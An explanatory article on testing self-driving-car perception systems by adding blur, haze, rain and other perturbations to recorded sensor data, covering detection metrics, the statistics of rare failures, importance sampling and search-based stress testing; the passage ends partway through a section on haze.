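# Testing automated-vehicle perception by perturbing recorded driving video

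## What is tested, and what it means to perturb a recording

An automated vehicle's perception system is the software that turns raw sensor measurements into a list of nearby objects, lanes and signals. The measurements come from cameras, often together with radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The vehicle steers and brakes according to this list, so if a pedestrian is missing from it, the rest of the software cannot brake in response to that pedestrian.

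Perturbation testing is a way to look for such omissions without new driving. Engineers slightly alter video that a vehicle has already recorded, for instance by adding blur, haze or glare, and run the perception system on the altered copy. If the system misses an object in the copy that it found in the original, it may have a weakness. Any such controlled change to sensor data is a perturbation, which some researchers call a mutation or a corruption.

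The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, is investigating what may be similar failures on public roads. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, concerns how the company's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, behaves when visibility is poor. NHTSA found that in one group of crashes under such conditions, the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, and the conditions at issue include glare and dust.

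### One frame through the software

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) describes a research car, a Volkswagen Passat with five 2.3-megapixel cameras. Each frame from one of these cameras is a grid of about 2.3 million pixels, and the software stores each pixel as numbers, usually three, for the amounts of red, green and blue.

The grid goes into a convolutional neural network, a common type of network for images. Each layer of the network slides small filters over its input and computes how well each patch fits each filter. Ansys' *Safety in Sight* (2020), an article from a maker of engineering software, describes the layers as screening for features such as straight or curved edges, colours and textures. Later layers combine these simple features into larger ones, such as a wheel or a pair of legs. Training sets the filters,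 using images in which people have already marked the objects, so no programmer has to specify what a pedestrian looks like.

The network outputs a list of detected objects, each with a class (pedestrian, car, stop sign), a bounding box (a rectangle around the object in pixel coordinates), and a detection score between 0 and 1. A network can give high scores to wrong answers, especially on inputs unlike its training data, so a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 percent chance of being right.

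The software then drops every entry whose score is below a chosen threshold. A tracker links the remaining boxes to those from earlier frames, so that the software treats a box that shifts a few pixels per frame as one pedestrian with a position and a speed. At 30 frames per second, one missed frame lasts 33 milliseconds, and the tracker can bridge it by extrapolating the pedestrian's motion. Thirty missed frames in a row last a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres.

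Prediction software estimates where each road user is heading from the tracks. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

Some developers have dropped these separate stages. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building "end-to-end" networks that go from sensor data straight to steering commands. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a small network of this type, which turns a camera image directly into a steering command. Because it produces no list of objects to compare, a tester who perturbs its input must measure how far the steering changes. Other designs mix the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a largely learned system that still produces explicit objects, and a separate layer that checks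 each planned trajectory before the vehicle follows it.

A vehicle may still detect an object that its camera misses. Radar can pick up objects through heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives this as one reason for combining the sensors. A test on camera video alone measures only the camera part of such a system. A car that relies only on cameras has no other type of sensor to detect what they miss.

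### Missed objects, false alarms and the threshold

To count a detector's errors, testers need to know what was really in the frame. They call this information ground truth, and it usually consists of boxes people drew by hand. A false negative is a real object that the detector does not report. A false positive is a reported object that is not there. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, shows a false negative in which a detector missed a bicyclist and a false positive in which a detector reported something on a bare lane marking.

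A detector's box almost never coincides exactly with the hand-drawn one, so testers need a rule for when the two count as the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU. For a ground-truth box A and a detected box B,

IoU = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B),

that is, the area the boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. The value is 0 when they do not touch and 1 when they match exactly.

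Suppose the ground-truth box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000. The detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 30 × 100 = 3,000 and the combined area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000, or 0.6. Many tests treat an IoU of 0.5 or more as a match, so this pedestrian counts as found. If the box were 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would fall to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33. Under the same rule, the detector would then have made two errors, because the pedestrian would be a false negative and the misplaced box a false positive.

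The score threshold determines which kind of error a detector makes more often. In a hypothetical frame with four pedestrians, the detector gives them scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.55 and 0.34. It also mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian with a score of 0.48, and a shadow for one with a score of 0.27.

| Threshold | Pedestrians found | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
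| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

No threshold gets everything right here, because the signpost scores higher than the fourth pedestrian. A low threshold protects pedestrians but makes the car react to things that are not there, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. European type-approval rules include tests for overreaction as well as for collisions. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires a fully automated vehicle to avoid hitting a pedestrian in its lane and forbids it to brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

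The example also shows how a mild perturbation can have a large effect. With a threshold of 0.5, a slight blur that lowers the third pedestrian's score from 0.55 to 0.47 removes that pedestrian from the list, even though the score has barely changed.

### Two meanings of "edge"

In image processing, an edge is a line where brightness or colour changes sharply, such as the outline of a person against a wall or the border of a painted lane. Edge-detection software is older than today's neural networks, and EE World's *Simulations help explain why autonomous vehicles do stupid things* mentions it as a technique for recognising lane dividers and road signs. Neural networks also have filters that respond to edges. Blur weakens edges by spreading a sharp change over several pixels.

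In ordinary engineering, an edge case is a situation at some extreme or boundary. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years and helped found the testing company Edge Case Research, proposes a different definition for automated vehicles in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Under this definition, an edge case is something under-represented in the training data or absent from it, regardless of how rare it looks to a person. Winter parkas are ordinary clothing, but they are an edge case for a network whose training images were all taken in summer.

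Some edge cases are novel objects, such as an elephant on an American city street, an example from Koopman's *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026). Others are familiar objects with an unfamiliar attribute. Koopman's team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had never been trained on images from rain or construction zones.

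The harder cases, in his account, are new combinations of familiar objects. Any decent training set will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the sign on a loose pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. The correct behaviour differs even though the two scenes contain almost the same objects.

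Koopman accepts that, under his definition, every mistake an automated vehicle makes comes from an edge case unless some equipment is faulty. The term therefore does little to explain a particular failure, because the failure is itself the evidence that training fell short. The definition is still useful because it prevents a company from dismissing a failure as a freak event when the situation was common but missing from the training data.

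Blur and haze can reproduce only some edge cases. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) classifies corner cases, a near-synonym, by level, with fog and rain at the "domain" level and overexposure at the "pixel" level. Perturbations can imitate both, but they cannot put an elephant into the street or a sign into a worker's hand. If the camera has already recorded an unusual combination like these, perturbing the recording can show that a detector recognizes it only weakly.

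### The test in four steps

The basic procedure is short.

1. Take a recording of real driving.
2. Make a copy and alter it in a known way, at a known strength.
3. Run the same software, the system under test, on the original and on the copy.
4. Compare the two outputs frame by frame.

Testers set the strength of a perturbation on a severity scale. Lambertenghi and colleagues used camera perturbations with five levels. The level affects how testers should interpret a miss. If the haze is so thick that a person could not see the pedestrian either, testers learn little about the software when it fails. The tool that Ansys describes keeps its changes small enough that a person can still recognise every object.

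Where ground truth exists, the comparison in step 4 can count false negatives and false positives in each version and report how many the perturbation added. Without it, the detector's output on the original video has to serve as the reference. This saves the labelling, but the comparison cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses in both versions. A difference also does not show which output is right, since a box that vanishes under blur may have been a false positive in the original.

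### Natural and adversarial perturbations

Most perturbations imitate something that happens to cameras. Lambertenghi and colleagues collected 41 perturbations for camera images. The noise group includes random speckle from a poor sensor signal and damage from image compression. The blur group includes an out-of-focus lens and camera motion, and the weather and lighting group includes rain, fog, snow, smoke and sun glare. Others, such as zigzag lines drawn across the picture, don't resemble anything a driver would meet and serve as general stress tests. All 41 are defined independently of the network being tested, so testers can apply the same fog at the same severity to any detector and compare one detector with another.

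An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to fool a particular network. An attacker with access to the network's internal values can work out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker lowers the score of the correct answer, then shift every pixel slightly in that direction. Koopman's 2018 slides reproduce a well-known case from a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in which a network no longer recognised a bus after a change so faint that the slide has to magnify it. Such changes can also be made in the physical world. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) cites DeepBillboard, a method that designs roadside billboards to disrupt a vehicle's steering over several frames.

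A successful adversarial attack proves that a damaging input exists close to a harmless one, which matters if someone may want to attack the vehicle. It does not show how often such an input would arise by chance, and a finely tuned pattern of pixels practically never would. Haze and defocus are common, so a miss under mild haze bears more directly on everyday safety, provided that the artificial haze resembles real haze. The EU regulation uses similar terms, requiring manufacturers to demonstrate that perception is robust against sensor malfunction and adverse environmental conditions.

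### Open loop and closed loop

If the software brakes during a replayed recording, the next frame still shows what the camera recorded as the original driver kept going. Engineers call this an open-loop test because the software's output does not affect the data it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the real or simulated vehicle and so changes what the sensors detect afterwards. The EU regulation defines both terms for virtual testing and gives a recorded traffic situation as its example of an open loop. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the regulation, did not change either definition.

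Closed-loop tests can also take place on a physical road. Lambertenghi and colleagues first applied their perturbations to stored recordings, which is an open-loop test. They later applied them to the live sensor data of the moving Passat, where each altered frame could change the steering and therefore the next view of the street.

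## Why driving more miles does not find the rare failures

The most direct way to test an automated vehicle is to drive it on public roads and count its failures. This works for frequent failures, but fatal crashes are so rare, even with human drivers, that tens of millions of miles without one would be little evidence that a fleet is safe.

### How far a fleet has to drive

Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is F fatal crashes per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is (1 − F)^N, which is very close to e^(−FN) when F is small. That chance falls below 5 percent once FN exceeds ln 20, or about 3. So after N miles without a fatal crash, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

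Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the exact form of this calculation to automated vehicles. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show that its own rate is no higher. Other claims need far more driving:

| What the miles must show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
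|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20 percent below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

An estimate based on x events has a relative error of about 1.96/√x at 95 percent confidence. Reducing the error to 20 percent therefore takes 96 deaths, which would occur over 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Driving 11 billion miles gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting an improvement of only 5 percent would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and 400 years to drive 8.8 billion.

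Waymo reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five US urban areas through June 2026. The total grows by about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is roughly nine times the rate of RAND's hypothetical fleet, but Waymo would still need 44 years at that pace to drive 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo has already driven enough miles to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. It counts 0.67 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77 for the same areas, and a gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance. Whether it has driven enough to compare deaths is less clear, because it groups them with serious injuries, so its figures do not show how many miles were free of deaths.

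The rule of three also assumes that every mile tests the same software under the same conditions. Waymo changes its software, so several versions drove the 271.3 million miles. Its five areas get almost no snow, so a clean record there does not bound the failure rate in a snowstorm. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

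*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, criticises RAND's estimates, along with similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. RAND calculated the 275 million miles without that approximation, so the criticism does not affect that figure. The error is also small where the expected count is 96 deaths, but it is large for very safe vehicles. For a fleet with a death rate 80 percent below that of human drivers, RAND's formula gives about 177 million miles to prove an improvement. This must be too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

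### A hundred kinds of surprise, or a hundred thousand

Besides measuring a rate, developers drive to find and fix faults. Koopman's 2018 slides include a short calculation of how much that can achieve.

He assumes that a vehicle should have no more than one critical mishap per 100 million miles. Testing it for several times that distance would take about a billion miles, or some 25 round trips on every road in the world. He then supposes that the vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and compares two cases. In the first there are 100 kinds of surprise, all equally common, and in the second there are 100,000, also equally common.

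| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises of any kind | one per million miles | one per million miles |
| Surprises of one particular kind | one per 100 million miles | one per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds that turn up | practically all, about ten times each | about 1 percent, nearly all of them once |
| Rate after engineers fix every kind they saw | close to zero | one per 1.01 million miles |

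The last figure is easy to check. About 1,000 of the 100,000 kinds of surprise have turned up, so 99,000 remain. Each still occurs once per 100 billion miles, which adds up to 0.99 surprises per million miles, or one per 1.01 million miles. The engineers have repaired ten times as many faults as in the 100-kind case but reduced the rate of surprises by only 1 percent.

More driving finds new kinds of surprise very slowly. The fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles to meet even half of the 100,000 kinds, which would take nearly 350 years at Waymo's present pace. But Americans as a whole drive about three trillion miles a year, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), so each kind would occur about 30 times a year on US roads.

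The calculation optimistically assumes that every repair works. In his more recent essay on edge cases, Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end networks make unwanted behavior harder to train away, but calls this speculation. If repairs often fail, the 100-kind world does not reach zero either.

### Is the tail really heavy?

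A distribution has a heavy tail when its rare events together make up a large share of the total, even though each is negligible alone. Surprises on the road may be distributed this way, but this is a hypothesis. Koopman put a question mark after the term on his 2018 slide, and in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) he wrote only that a heavy tail "could" make it impossible to reach safety by repeatedly driving and fixing failures.

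The recent essay makes its case more confidently, but it still relies on arguments and examples and contains no count. One argument is an analogy with a lottery. A sample of a million tickets will probably not include a grand prize, so anyone who studied only that sample would miss the most important outcome. Another argument is that ordinary things combine in a very large number of ways, often depending on local habits. Koopman's examples include Halloween, and students who run from a bus across a busy road a few minutes before classes start. The argument from combinations is plausible, but it shows only that many situations are possible, not how many of them would make a given vehicle fail.

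Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to help vehicles out of confusing situations, which he also sees as an admission of defeat. This is weak evidence, since remote staff would be useful even if there were only a few hard problems. The growing number of embarrassing incidents in the news is equally weak evidence, because a larger fleet has more incidents however failures are distributed.

Crash statistics do not show which of Koopman's two worlds we are in. Quartz reports that Waymo had 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over about 220 million miles, and Waymo reports 95 percent fewer over 271.3 million. A steady rate is consistent with both worlds, which have the same rate until someone starts fixing failures. According to Infobae, Koopman complains that such aggregate figures can understate edge cases and minor incidents.

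A company with a large fleet could test the hypothesis by sorting the surprises in its logs into kinds and counting how many are of a kind it has seen before. After a billion miles and 1,000 surprises, about 900 would be repeats if there were 100 kinds, but only about five if there were 100,000.

However, the answer would depend on how finely the company sorted the surprises. The early perception system that had trouble with yellow clothing might have missed a child in a raincoat, a road worker and a cyclist in a bright jacket. Someone sorting by scene would log three surprises, each seen once, even though the engineer retraining the network would have only one weakness to fix.

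Altered recordings may help if thousands of different surprises come from a much smaller number of weaknesses, because engineers can then look for those weaknesses directly in scenes the fleet has already recorded, without waiting for each surprise to happen. Koopman makes this connection in *Safety Validation and Edge Case Testing for Autonomous Vehicles (Slides)*, which presents the problem of the heavy tail alongside changes to camera images as a way to make a system more robust. His NASA slides also promote Hologram, a commercial tool, as a scalable way to test on edge cases. How much of the tail such tests can cover depends on how many surprises share a cause, which nobody has measured either.

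### Finding failures and estimating their rate

A tester who deliberately picks difficult clips will see more failures per hour of testing, but the raw count then doesn't measure how often the vehicle would fail on the road. The test may still produce a good list of failures. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) want a test to estimate risk without distortion from the choice of test cases and, separately, to rank the failures so that engineers know which to repair first.

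Importance sampling is a way to get a rate from a deliberately unbalanced test. Let P(x) be the probability of meeting clip x in ordinary driving, and Q(x) the probability that the tester picks it. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on the clip and 0 if it does not. After n clips, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Each failure is weighted by P(x)/Q(x), the probability of its clip on the road divided by its probability in the test. The estimate is correct on average because averaging f(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over clips drawn with probability Q(x) cancels Q(x) and gives the sum of f(x) × P(x), which is the failure rate in ordinary driving. The tester must only make sure that Q(x) is not zero for any clip on which the system could fail.

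Take an invented example. Strong glare appears in 0.1 percent of road clips, but a tester fills half of a set of 1,000 clips with it. The system fails on ten clips, all with glare. The raw failure rate is 1 percent. Each glare clip has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the weighted estimate is

10 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00002,

or 2 failures per 100,000 clips. If the tester had drawn clips from ordinary driving without any preference, it would have taken about 500,000 of them to see ten failures.

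The saving depends on where the other failures are. Each clip without glare has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or almost 2, so a single failure among the 500 ordinary clips would have raised the estimate from 2 to about 202 per 100,000. The rule of three also applies to these clips, so 500 without a failure show only that the rate in ordinary clips is below 3/500, or 600 per 100,000. To show that ordinary clips add no more than 2 per 100,000, the tester would need about 150,000 of them without a failure. Importance sampling is efficient when the tester already knows, from other evidence, which conditions cause most of the failures.

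O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used an adaptive version to estimate the probability of an accident in a simulator that ran a complete driving system. The program changes Q as results come in, so that it samples more from the regions where failures occur.

Synthetic perturbations can also bias the estimate. Suppose the 500 glare clips in the example are clear recordings to which the tester has added artificial glare. The weight of 0.002 corrects for how often glare occurs, but not for differences in appearance between artificial and real glare. The system failed on 10 of the 500 clips, or 2 percent. If real glare is harsher and the system fails on 10 percent of real glare clips, the true rate is 10 per 100,000, five times the estimate. If most real glare is mild and the system fails on 0.2 percent, the estimate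 is ten times too high.

To correct this, the tester would need to know how likely each pattern of glare is, both on the road and in the software that draws it. The software may provide the second probability, but estimating the first would require a large collection of real glare, and a tester who had one would have less need for artificial glare. There may also be patterns that the software never draws, such as a low sun reflected in a wet road. Q(x) is zero for these patterns, so no weighting can include them in the estimate. Unless the artificial glare closely matches real glare, the ten failures can show an engineer what to investigate but can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

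### Searching recorded scenes for likely failures

Testers can search for failures instead of sampling at random. In *How Do We Fail*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) searched for the most probable sequence of perturbations that would make a perception system fail. They used lidar, which measures a scene as a cloud of points, rather than camera images, but the method does not depend on the sensor.

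Delecki and colleagues took their recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes with ground-truth boxes. They used 123 clear-weather scenes that the system under test had not been trained on. The system chained three published programs: a detector, a tracker and a predictor. They simulated rain with a physical model that deletes some lidar points, adds errors to the measured distances, and inserts false points where the laser would have hit a drop.

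The method is a form of adaptive stress testing, which Mykel Kochenderfer, one of the paper's co-authors, had earlier helped to develop for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A search program steps through the recording, and at each step it picks a random seed, a number that determines exactly which points the simulated rain affects. The rain model also returns the probability of that particular outcome. The program then receives a reward:

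- the logarithm of that probability at each step before a failure;
- zero when the system fails;
- a large penalty if the recording ends without a failure.

Since the sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, the sequence with the highest total reward is the most probable one that ends in failure. The program searched for it with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of choices and spends more of its attempts on branches that have produced high rewards. The program could make up to 2,000 attempts per scene and had no access to the perception system's internals.

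In a small demonstration without rain, each lidar point on one chosen car had a 10 percent chance of disappearing. Each deletion makes a sequence nine times less probable, so the search looks for the failure that needs the fewest deletions. It found that deleting 15 points in a single step was enough to cause a failure. The detector then estimated that the car was facing almost backwards, and the predictor forecast that it would move in the opposite direction. ISO, an adversarial method that deletes the points on which the detector relies most, removed 112 points in total, and the detector never detected the car.

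In the main experiment, a failure meant that the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or that all five leading predictions ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's actual position. Errors that the system also made without rain did not count. For comparison, Delecki and colleagues ran ISO and a purely random search with the same number of attempts.

| Method | Perturbation | Scenes with a failure | Average observations up to the failure |
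|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Rain, 20–40 mm/h | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random search | Rain, 20–40 mm/h | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| Tree search | Rain, 5–15 mm/h | 31.7% | 8.6 |
| Random search | Rain, 5–15 mm/h | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| ISO | Points deleted from vehicles | 69.1% | 5.8 |

ISO found failures in the most scenes, but did so by deleting an average of 8.1 percent of the points on the affected vehicle. The tree search in heavy rain removed about 0.04 percent. Rain is very unlikely to remove exactly the points a detector needs from a car, so an engineer learns less about driving in bad weather from ISO's failures.

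The tree search found more failures than random search, and those failures occurred sooner. The perturbations were about the same size in both. The tree search took 90 minutes per scene on a desktop computer, compared with 60 for random search, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computing time.

All the failures in the table were tracking failures, because a system that has lost track of a vehicle makes no prediction for it. Delecki and colleagues therefore repeated the lighter-rain experiment and counted only wrong predictions. The tree search found a wrong prediction in 29.3 percent of scenes and random search found one in 21.9 percent, while ISO found none.

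The 51.2 percent is the share of scenes in which a program with 2,000 attempts found a pattern of raindrops that caused a failure, so it does not estimate how often the system fails in heavy rain. "Most probable" means probable according to the rain model. Delecki and colleagues intended the failures as examples for developers to work on. In one, the test vehicle is waiting at a traffic light when the car on its left pulls away straight ahead. With the simulated rain, the software predicts that this car will turn right, across the test vehicle's path. A vehicle that acted on the prediction might brake hard for no reason, although an open-loop test cannot confirm that.

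## Blur and haze applied to person detectors

Systems that use camera images can fail after much simpler changes than the raindrop patterns that Delecki and colleagues needed a search program to find. In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues applied blur, haze and similar perturbations to pictures of people. In some cases, a barely perceptible change made a detector's performance collapse.

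The study came from the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) at Carnegie Mellon University, and Koopman was a co-author. NREC has built autonomous machines, including harvesters and forklifts, for more than 30 years. The slides from Koopman's NASA talk describe an older kind of robustness test at NREC, in which one program altered messages inside a vehicle's network while another checked whether the vehicle broke a safety rule. The slides also show a robot that spun its arm like a windmill after receiving a joint angle of infinity. Software can reject an infinite angle because no real joint has one, but a blurred picture contains only valid pixel values, so no simple check will catch it and testers need another way to measure the blur's effect.

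### Orchards, stereo cameras and detectors

Pezzementi and colleagues chose person detection as an example of a safety-critical task and tested several detectors that were state of the art at the time. Some of their perturbations used only the picture. Two new ones, haze and defocus, which they called "contextual", also used the distance from the camera to each part of the scene. They took these distances from stereo images, which are pairs of pictures from two cameras mounted side by side.

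NREC already had labelled stereo video of people in apple and orange orchards, filmed from a tractor and a pickup truck, which Pezzementi, Tabor and other colleagues had published with *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017). The paper's benchmark includes 76,000 labelled images of people. The perturbation study probably used this material, and if so, its figures do not apply directly to city streets. Orchard workers bend and reach into trees, leaves hide parts of their bodies, and the foliage behind them moves in the wind. Even without perturbation, detectors that had done well on urban pedestrians did less well in the orchards.

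The benchmark's web page, NREC's *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture*, compares several detectors. One is MS-CNN, a convolutional network that detects objects at several of its layers so that it can find both small and large ones. The best-known figures from the perturbation study are for MS-CNN.

### How many false alarms it takes to keep one person

A drop in detection score from 0.9 to 0.6 may be harmless in one detector and serious in another, depending on how many signposts and shadows also score 0.6. Pezzementi and colleagues therefore converted the score for each person into a number of false alarms.

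Let R(τ) be the average number of false positives per image when the threshold is τ. If a person has a score of s, the threshold must be no higher than s for the detector to report that person, so keeping the person costs R(s) false positives per image. After the perturbation the score is s′ and the cost is R(s′). The increase in orders of magnitude is

log₁₀(R(s′) / R(s)).

The following values of R are invented, and the last column assumes a camera that records 30 frames per second.

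| Threshold | False positives per image | False positives over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0001 | one every 5.6 minutes |
| 0.80 | 0.001 | one every 33 seconds |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | one every 3.3 seconds |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 3 per second |
| 0.05 | 1 | 30 per second |
| 0.01 | 10 | 300 per second |

Suppose a person's score falls from 0.95 to 0.20. The detector can still find this person, but only at a threshold that produces 1,000 times as many false alarms. If the score falls to 0.01, the threshold needed produces 100,000 times as many. No vehicle could use a detector that raises 300 false alarms a second, so in practice the detector would miss this person.

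Koopman's blog post about *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018) shows examples of MS-CNN under moderate blur and haze. In each one, the false-positive rate required to detect the person rose by three to five orders of magnitude. Pezzementi and colleagues chose these images because they showed the largest changes. The examples prove that such failures exist, but blur and haze may have barely affected detection of a typical person in the dataset.

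An average can also hide such cases. If a detector stops detecting ten of 76,000 people, the share detected falls by about 0.01 percentage points. NREC's orchard benchmark averages a detector's performance over false-positive rates from 0.001 to 0.1, a range of two orders of magnitude. Each of the worst examples moved by more than that entire range.

If the detector never produces more than 100 false positives per image, even at its lowest threshold, then a person who disappeared after a jump of five orders of magnitude must originally have been detectable at 0.001 false positives per image or fewer. MS-CNN had found this person easily in the original picture, so a tester who looked only at the original score would have had no reason to suspect a weakness.

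The measure depends on which images the tester uses to calculate R. Haze may lower the scores of false positives as well as those of people, so lowering the threshold in haze may cause fewer false alarms than the curve for clear images predicts. But a vehicle can benefit from this only if it detects the haze and lowers its threshold. It is unlikely to do so for haze that a person can barely see, so the curve for clear images is a fair choice for slight perturbations.

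Calculating R also requires ground truth, whereas Hologram, which members of the same circle built, works on unlabelled video.

### What blur does to an image edge

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow the bell curve

G(x) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) × exp(−x² / 2σ²),

where x is the distance from the pixel and σ, also in pixels, is the severity.

Take an image edge where brightness jumps by ΔI, for example between a dark coat and a pale wall. Blurring the jump turns it into a ramp. The slope of the ramp at each point is ΔI × G(x), because the derivative of a blurred step is the bell curve itself multiplied by the height of the step. The slope is steepest at x = 0, where it equals

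ΔI / (σ√(2π)).

Cameras commonly store brightness in 256 levels. If a coat and the wall behind it differ by 100 levels, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels reduces the steepest slope at the edge between them to about 40 levels per pixel at σ = 1 and 13 at σ = 3. Away from the edge, the coat and the wall still differ by 100 levels. Narrow objects lose contrast because the blurred edges on their two sides overlap. The middle of a stripe w pixels wide keeps a fraction erf(w / (2√2 σ)) of its original contrast, where erf is the error function.

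| σ (pixels) | Peak slope of a 100-level edge | Width of the ramp, from 10% to 90% | Contrast left in a 4-pixel stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 levels per pixel | 2.6 pixels | 95% |
| 2 | 20 levels per pixel | 5.1 pixels | 68% |
| 3 | 13 levels per pixel | 7.7 pixels | 50% |

The same blur therefore degrades the image of a distant person more than that of a near one. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object W metres wide and d metres away covers 2,000 × W/d pixels. A leg 16 centimetres wide covers 20 pixels at 16 metres and 4 pixels at 80 metres. With σ = 3 pixels, the nearer leg keeps nearly all the contrast at its centre, and the farther one keeps half.

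Blur weakens a person's outline unevenly. A dark jacket may have a contrast of 100 levels against the sky but only 20 against a hedge. At σ = 3, the brightness slope between the jacket and the hedge is less than 3 levels per pixel, similar to the variations within the leaves. The outline then has gaps, and the jacket may appear to merge with the hedge.

Blur affects lane borders in a similar way. A painted line 15 centimetres wide covers 4 pixels at 75 metres, so a blur of σ = 3 halves its contrast with the road. The line also looks wider, because the points where brightness changes fastest at its two borders are now about 6.5 pixels apart. The blur spreads light equally to both sides, so the line's centre doesn't move, and software that measures the centre can still be accurate if it detects the line. Software that follows only one border will place that border a little more than a pixel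 too far out.

Blurring a stored picture smooths out its sensor noise, which real defocus does not do. A real sensor adds noise after the lens has formed the image, so an out-of-focus picture is soft but still grainy. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and has a standard deviation of 5 levels, a Gaussian blur with σ = 3 reduces that deviation to about 0.5. Weak edges are then easier to detect than they would be in a real out-of-focus picture. A tester can correct for this by adding fresh noise after the blur.

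### Why defocus depends on distance

A lens focuses light from one distance to a sharp point on the sensor, while light from a point at any other distance forms a small disc. *RoboDepth* (2023), a benchmark for software that estimates distances, describes defocus as a Gaussian blur whose size depends on the object's distance from the camera.

The geometry of a simple lens gives the size. For a lens with an opening of D metres and a focal length of F pixels, focused at d₀ metres, a point at d metres forms a disc with a diameter of about

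c = D × F × |1/d − 1/d₀| pixels.

With an opening of 3 millimetres and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, D × F is 6. Suppose a fault shifts the focus to 2 metres.

| Distance of the object | Diameter of the blur disc |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 0 pixels |
| 4 m | 1.5 pixels |
| 10 m | 2.4 pixels |
| 20 m | 2.7 pixels |
| 80 m | 2.9 pixels |

With this fault, a child directly in front of the car would be sharp while everyone farther away was blurred. A single Gaussian blur applied to the whole picture blurs them all equally, so a tester who wants to imitate the fault must know the distance d for every pixel.

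### Why haze depends on distance

Haze scatters some of the light that travels from an object to the camera, and it also scatters daylight into the camera's line of sight. If a pixel has brightness I in clear air, its brightness in haze is

I′ = I × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

Here t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, A is the brightness of the haze, and β is its density per metre. For two neighbouring pixels at the same distance, subtracting one from the other cancels the term A × (1 − t), so the haze multiplies their contrast by t.

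| Distance | Contrast left at β = 0.003 | Contrast left at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 94% | 82% |
| 40 m | 89% | 67% |
| 80 m | 79% | 45% |
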